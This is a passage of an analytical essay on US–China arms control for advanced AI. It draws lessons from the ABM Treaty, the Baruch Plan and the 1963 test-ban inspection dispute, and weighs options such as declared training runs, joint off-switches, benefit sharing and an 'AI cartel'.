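The United States proposed strict limits on missile defences in 1967 (NTI's *ABM Treaty*). The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the reasoning at the time, but five years later both governments promised not to defend their whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could defend two areas, placed so that the defences could not grow into a national system (FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). They later cut this to one area with 100 launchers. Each side checked the other by "national technical means",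 mostly satellites, and a joint commission oversaw compliance (Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). Neither side had to admit inspectors. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

An agreement to keep AI projects vulnerable would be harder to check. Satellites could spot a data centre being built underground, but nobody could count the copies of a model's weights. States would also have to give up more. As Mueller notes, the United States stayed vulnerable to nuclear attack far more because of the physics of missile defence than because it wanted to be vulnerable. The superpowers gave up a defence that would have worked badly, whereas backup copies of a model are cheap and work well. The American AI industry is also large, full of duplication and mostly private, so the government would struggle to make it vulnerable even if it wanted to.

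Mazarr's objection to MAIM applies here too, since the ABM Treaty protected each side's ability to strike second, not first.

The two kinds of advice conflict because a leader cannot be both well protected and easy to stop. In the earlier example, an open strike removed half of a 100-unit danger and did 12 units of harm to the attacker. Suppose again that the laggard thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the danger is real, and will know for certain in a year.

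| The leader's computers | Laggard's average gain from striking now | Average gain from waiting a year | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay exposed | 3 | 11.4 | Waits, then strikes if the danger is real |
| Already hardened, so a strike removes a tenth of the danger | −9 | 0 | Never strikes |
| Exposed now, hardened within a year | 3 | 0 | Strikes now |

If the leader leaves its projects exposed, it gains a year, because its rival knows it can still act later. Hardening them protects the leader for longer, but the months of construction are dangerous. A leader that intends to harden its projects should therefore do it early, before its rival is frightened enough to consider an attack.

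### Threatening the attacker

The United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China, so threatening retaliation may cost it less than protecting every laboratory. Mueller thinks the threat would work best against a large, open attack, because crippling the whole American AI industry would take enough force to risk a nuclear response. An American attack on China's AI projects would carry much the same risk.

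Retaliation in kind would not be enough, because a laggard might gladly lose its own AI projects if it could destroy the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something else that its rival valued, and the rival might doubt that the leader would start a wider conflict over a spoiled training run. A public red line could make the threat more believable, but it would give up the advantages of vagueness. Mueller also mentions putting likely targets near civilians so that an attack seems more certain to escalate, though the civilians might oppose this.

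The threat is much weaker against covert sabotage. Suppose retaliation would inflict a loss of 50 units on the saboteur, and the leader would retaliate half the time if it identified the culprit. If the chance of identification is one in 50, the expected loss is only half a unit. In the worked example, covert sabotage would then be worthwhile once the chance of a decisive advantage passed 10 percent, barely above the original 7.5 percent. Doubling the loss from retaliation would raise the threshold only to 12.5 percent, whereas raising the chance of identification to three in five would raise it to 82.5 percent.

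Getting better at tracing attacks would therefore deter more than making fiercer threats. It also frightens only those planning an attack, and Mueller considers it desirable without reservation. But the leader has to convince potential attackers beforehand that it would trace an attack, which is difficult if it keeps its methods secret.

Threats also work only if the laggard trusts the leader to punish it for attacking and leave it alone otherwise. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, although the Americans were much stronger, because its leaders were desperate about what continued peace would bring. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AGI race might feel the same way. To deter a desperate government, the leader may need to offer it a better peace as well as threaten retaliation.

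### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to negotiate an end to its atomic monopoly in 1946. A report by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed international control of atomic energy. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, the report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that Washington mistrusted Moscow. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a veteran presidential adviser, to present the plan. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which the Soviet Union would not have been able to veto in the UN Security Council.

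Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own (Los Alamos National Laboratory). The United States therefore offered to reduce its stockpile in stages, each following a new stage of international control. It would eliminate its last bombs only when the new authority could ensure that no other state could make one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

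Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and setting up controls afterwards. Moscow also insisted on keeping its veto. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets also complained that talks could not be fair while the Americans could use their monopoly to coerce everyone else. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan that December, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council stopped it.

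Each side wanted the other to take the first large risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, and to trust the Americans to disarm later. Gromyko's would have required the United States to scrap its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Inspectors could have watched mines and factories, but they could not have guaranteed that the United States would give up its bombs as Baruch's plan promised.

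Stalin also had a good alternative to the plan, because he expected to have his own bomb soon. If an American government offered to share AGI once China had accepted inspections and stopped its own project, Chinese leaders who were only months behind would have a similar reason to refuse. An offer might do better if both sides gave something up at every stage. For example, the United States could release a batch of advanced chips each time China opened a data centre to inspectors. Neither country would then have to rely on a large promise about the distant future.

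### Three inspections or seven

After the Baruch Plan failed, the superpowers argued for years about inspections. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each side could photograph the other's military sites from the air (Time), but the Soviet Union refused. Satellites later let both countries take many of the same pictures without permission, which made it possible to check compliance with the ABM Treaty.

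In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, and each visit would also be a chance to spy. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

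Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 suspicious tremors in a year and that ten of them are secret tests. Inspectors who picked sites at random would have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test with three visits, and a 53 percent chance with seven. The governments never settled the dispute. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

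Daley applies the lesson to a possible agreement in which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size before it begins. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask to visit if they did not match. Chips might also use cryptography to prove how much computing they had done without revealing the training method. The agreement would give warning but would not limit how capable AI could become, so each government would give up less.

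A detailed record of a laboratory's computing might still reveal secrets by showing which experiments it considered promising, and better AI would help the other side work that out. If the laboratory released less detail, doubts about cheating would remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use them to demand more intrusive checks. Daley's main argument is that these problems interact, so easing one can make another worse.

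Monitoring could still prevent mistakes. In an earlier example, an intelligence agency raised false alarms in 10 percent of safe years, and only 32 percent of its alarms were right. If declaring training runs cut false alarms to 1 percent of safe years, about 83 percent of alarms would be right. The laggard would have fewer reasons to attack a harmless project, but more confidence when it saw a dangerous one. So monitoring alone would do more to prevent an attack over an imagined lead than to make a real one tolerable.

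The leader may also refuse to be monitored. Daley thinks both sides would accept monitoring that provides warning if neither expected a lead to last. But if the leader expected a decisive advantage, it would be worse off if it revealed how close it was to getting one. The test-ban negotiators had an easier task, because by 1963 both superpowers had large arsenals and neither expected one more test to give it control over the other.

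### A joint off-switch

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help inspect a rival's project, perhaps reporting only whether it followed the rules and keeping everything else confidential. They suggest that states could also go beyond inspections and build joint off-switches to halt a dangerous project. They separately describe chips that stop working unless someone renews their authorisation. A joint switch could work similarly, with Washington and Beijing each holding a key.

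A switch could give a frightened rival an alternative to sabotage. The rival could stop the leader's training run, ask for an explanation, and let it resume a week later with nothing destroyed.

If both governments must agree to use the switch, the leader can refuse to halt its project and the laggard gains nothing. If either can use it alone, China could shut down American data centres during a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. The United States would have to trust China not to abuse the switch, and China would have to trust that the United States had no large stock of chips outside the system. Inspectors could compare chips with factory records, but they might miss older chips or ones made in a secret factory.

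The nuclear record is discouraging. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto over punishment, and no nuclear power has ever let a rival switch off its weapons. Unlike warheads, AGI would also be useful to the civilian economy, so interrupting it would be more expensive. A switch that covered only the largest training runs and left everyday AI services alone would be easier to accept.

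### Sharing the benefits

A trailing state might accept second place more easily if it shared in the gains. Mueller suggests joint AI development and technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies. Even an international project that excluded China might reassure Beijing a little, if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to restrain Washington.

The laggard would have to trust the leader to keep sharing once the leader was too strong to need its goodwill. Mueller therefore thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Internet access to an American model would fit, because the United States could withdraw it after an attack. But the United States could also withdraw access for no good reason, and it has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Giving China the model's weights would be a more lasting reward, but the United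 States could never take them back, and China could use them to prepare an attack.

A promise to share benefits would be easier to check than most promises about AGI, because anyone could see whether the benefits were arriving. North Korea's 1994 nuclear freeze is a partial precedent. It postponed a crisis for several years but did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb. The two sides were also far less equal than the United States and China are.

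### The dead zone and the AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors would have to look closely to tell military AI from civilian AI, and doing so would reveal other secrets, because AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces.

When IAEA inspectors visit a nuclear power station, they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors checking a general AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and details of how the army uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are fundamentally flawed.

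They would rather make military AI easier to recognise. In the 1960s the superpowers launched space rockets and long-range nuclear missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. These choices made the missiles easier to tell apart from civilian rockets, although arms control was not the reason for them.

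Vaynman and Volpe propose that an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies do something similar on purpose. Members would put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on special chips or isolated networks, and require it to give reasons that people can follow. Auditors would check these features, and countries outside the cartel would have to adopt them to buy advanced military AI. They model the cartel on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed on rules for nuclear exports and kept sensitive technology from countries such as India.

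Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies might similarly want access to military customers and a say in rules that governments would probably write anyway.

The cartel requires less trust than an off-switch. Watermarks can identify military systems, but a system without one isn't necessarily civilian, so auditors would still have to look for unmarked weapons. That brings back the problem of secrets. The laggard may also most fear a general model in a commercial laboratory, rather than an AI-equipped drone.

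Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small or short-lived advantage, and if reaching AGI first did not let one state eliminate its rivals. They expect both conditions to hold because they think American and Chinese AI will stay roughly level. If they are right, the cartel could prevent a good deal of suspicion, but the AGI lead would already be fairly tolerable. The cartel offers much less if one state pulls far ahead.

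### Détente before parity

Ferguson is more worried about a large lead and wants an agreement sooner. He writes that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons in the first Cold War until it had caught up. He thinks China needs to discuss limits on AI now because it is behind and therefore has reason to fear an American attack. The United States should want an agreement too, since an uncontrolled arms race would strain its finances and might provoke China to move against Taiwan.

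He proposes that the two countries use their shared dominance of AI to stop others from getting models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. The precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime of the late 1960s, in which the superpowers cooperated to keep the bomb from spreading while still competing with each other. Fearon also expects the leading states to share an interest in controlling AI that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, though he warns that it would be hard to separate useful research from dangerous research.

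The Soviet response to the Baruch Plan in 1946 counts against Ferguson's view that weakness will make China negotiate. The Soviet Union was further behind then than China is now, and it preferred catching up to accepting the plan. Its reasons for refusing would apply to any AI agreement that froze the American lead. The later agreements also support his argument less than he implies, because by then neither superpower had to accept inferiority.

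A non-proliferation agreement would be easier for China to accept, because it could go on competing with the United States. But China would have to stop its companies from publishing their best models, and they have built much of their business on doing so. American companies would have to restrict their models as well. Each government could easily see whether the other's companies were still publishing powerful models, so this part of the agreement would need little trust. Neither government could see which models the other's companies kept private, and both countries would keep their own most dangerous systems.
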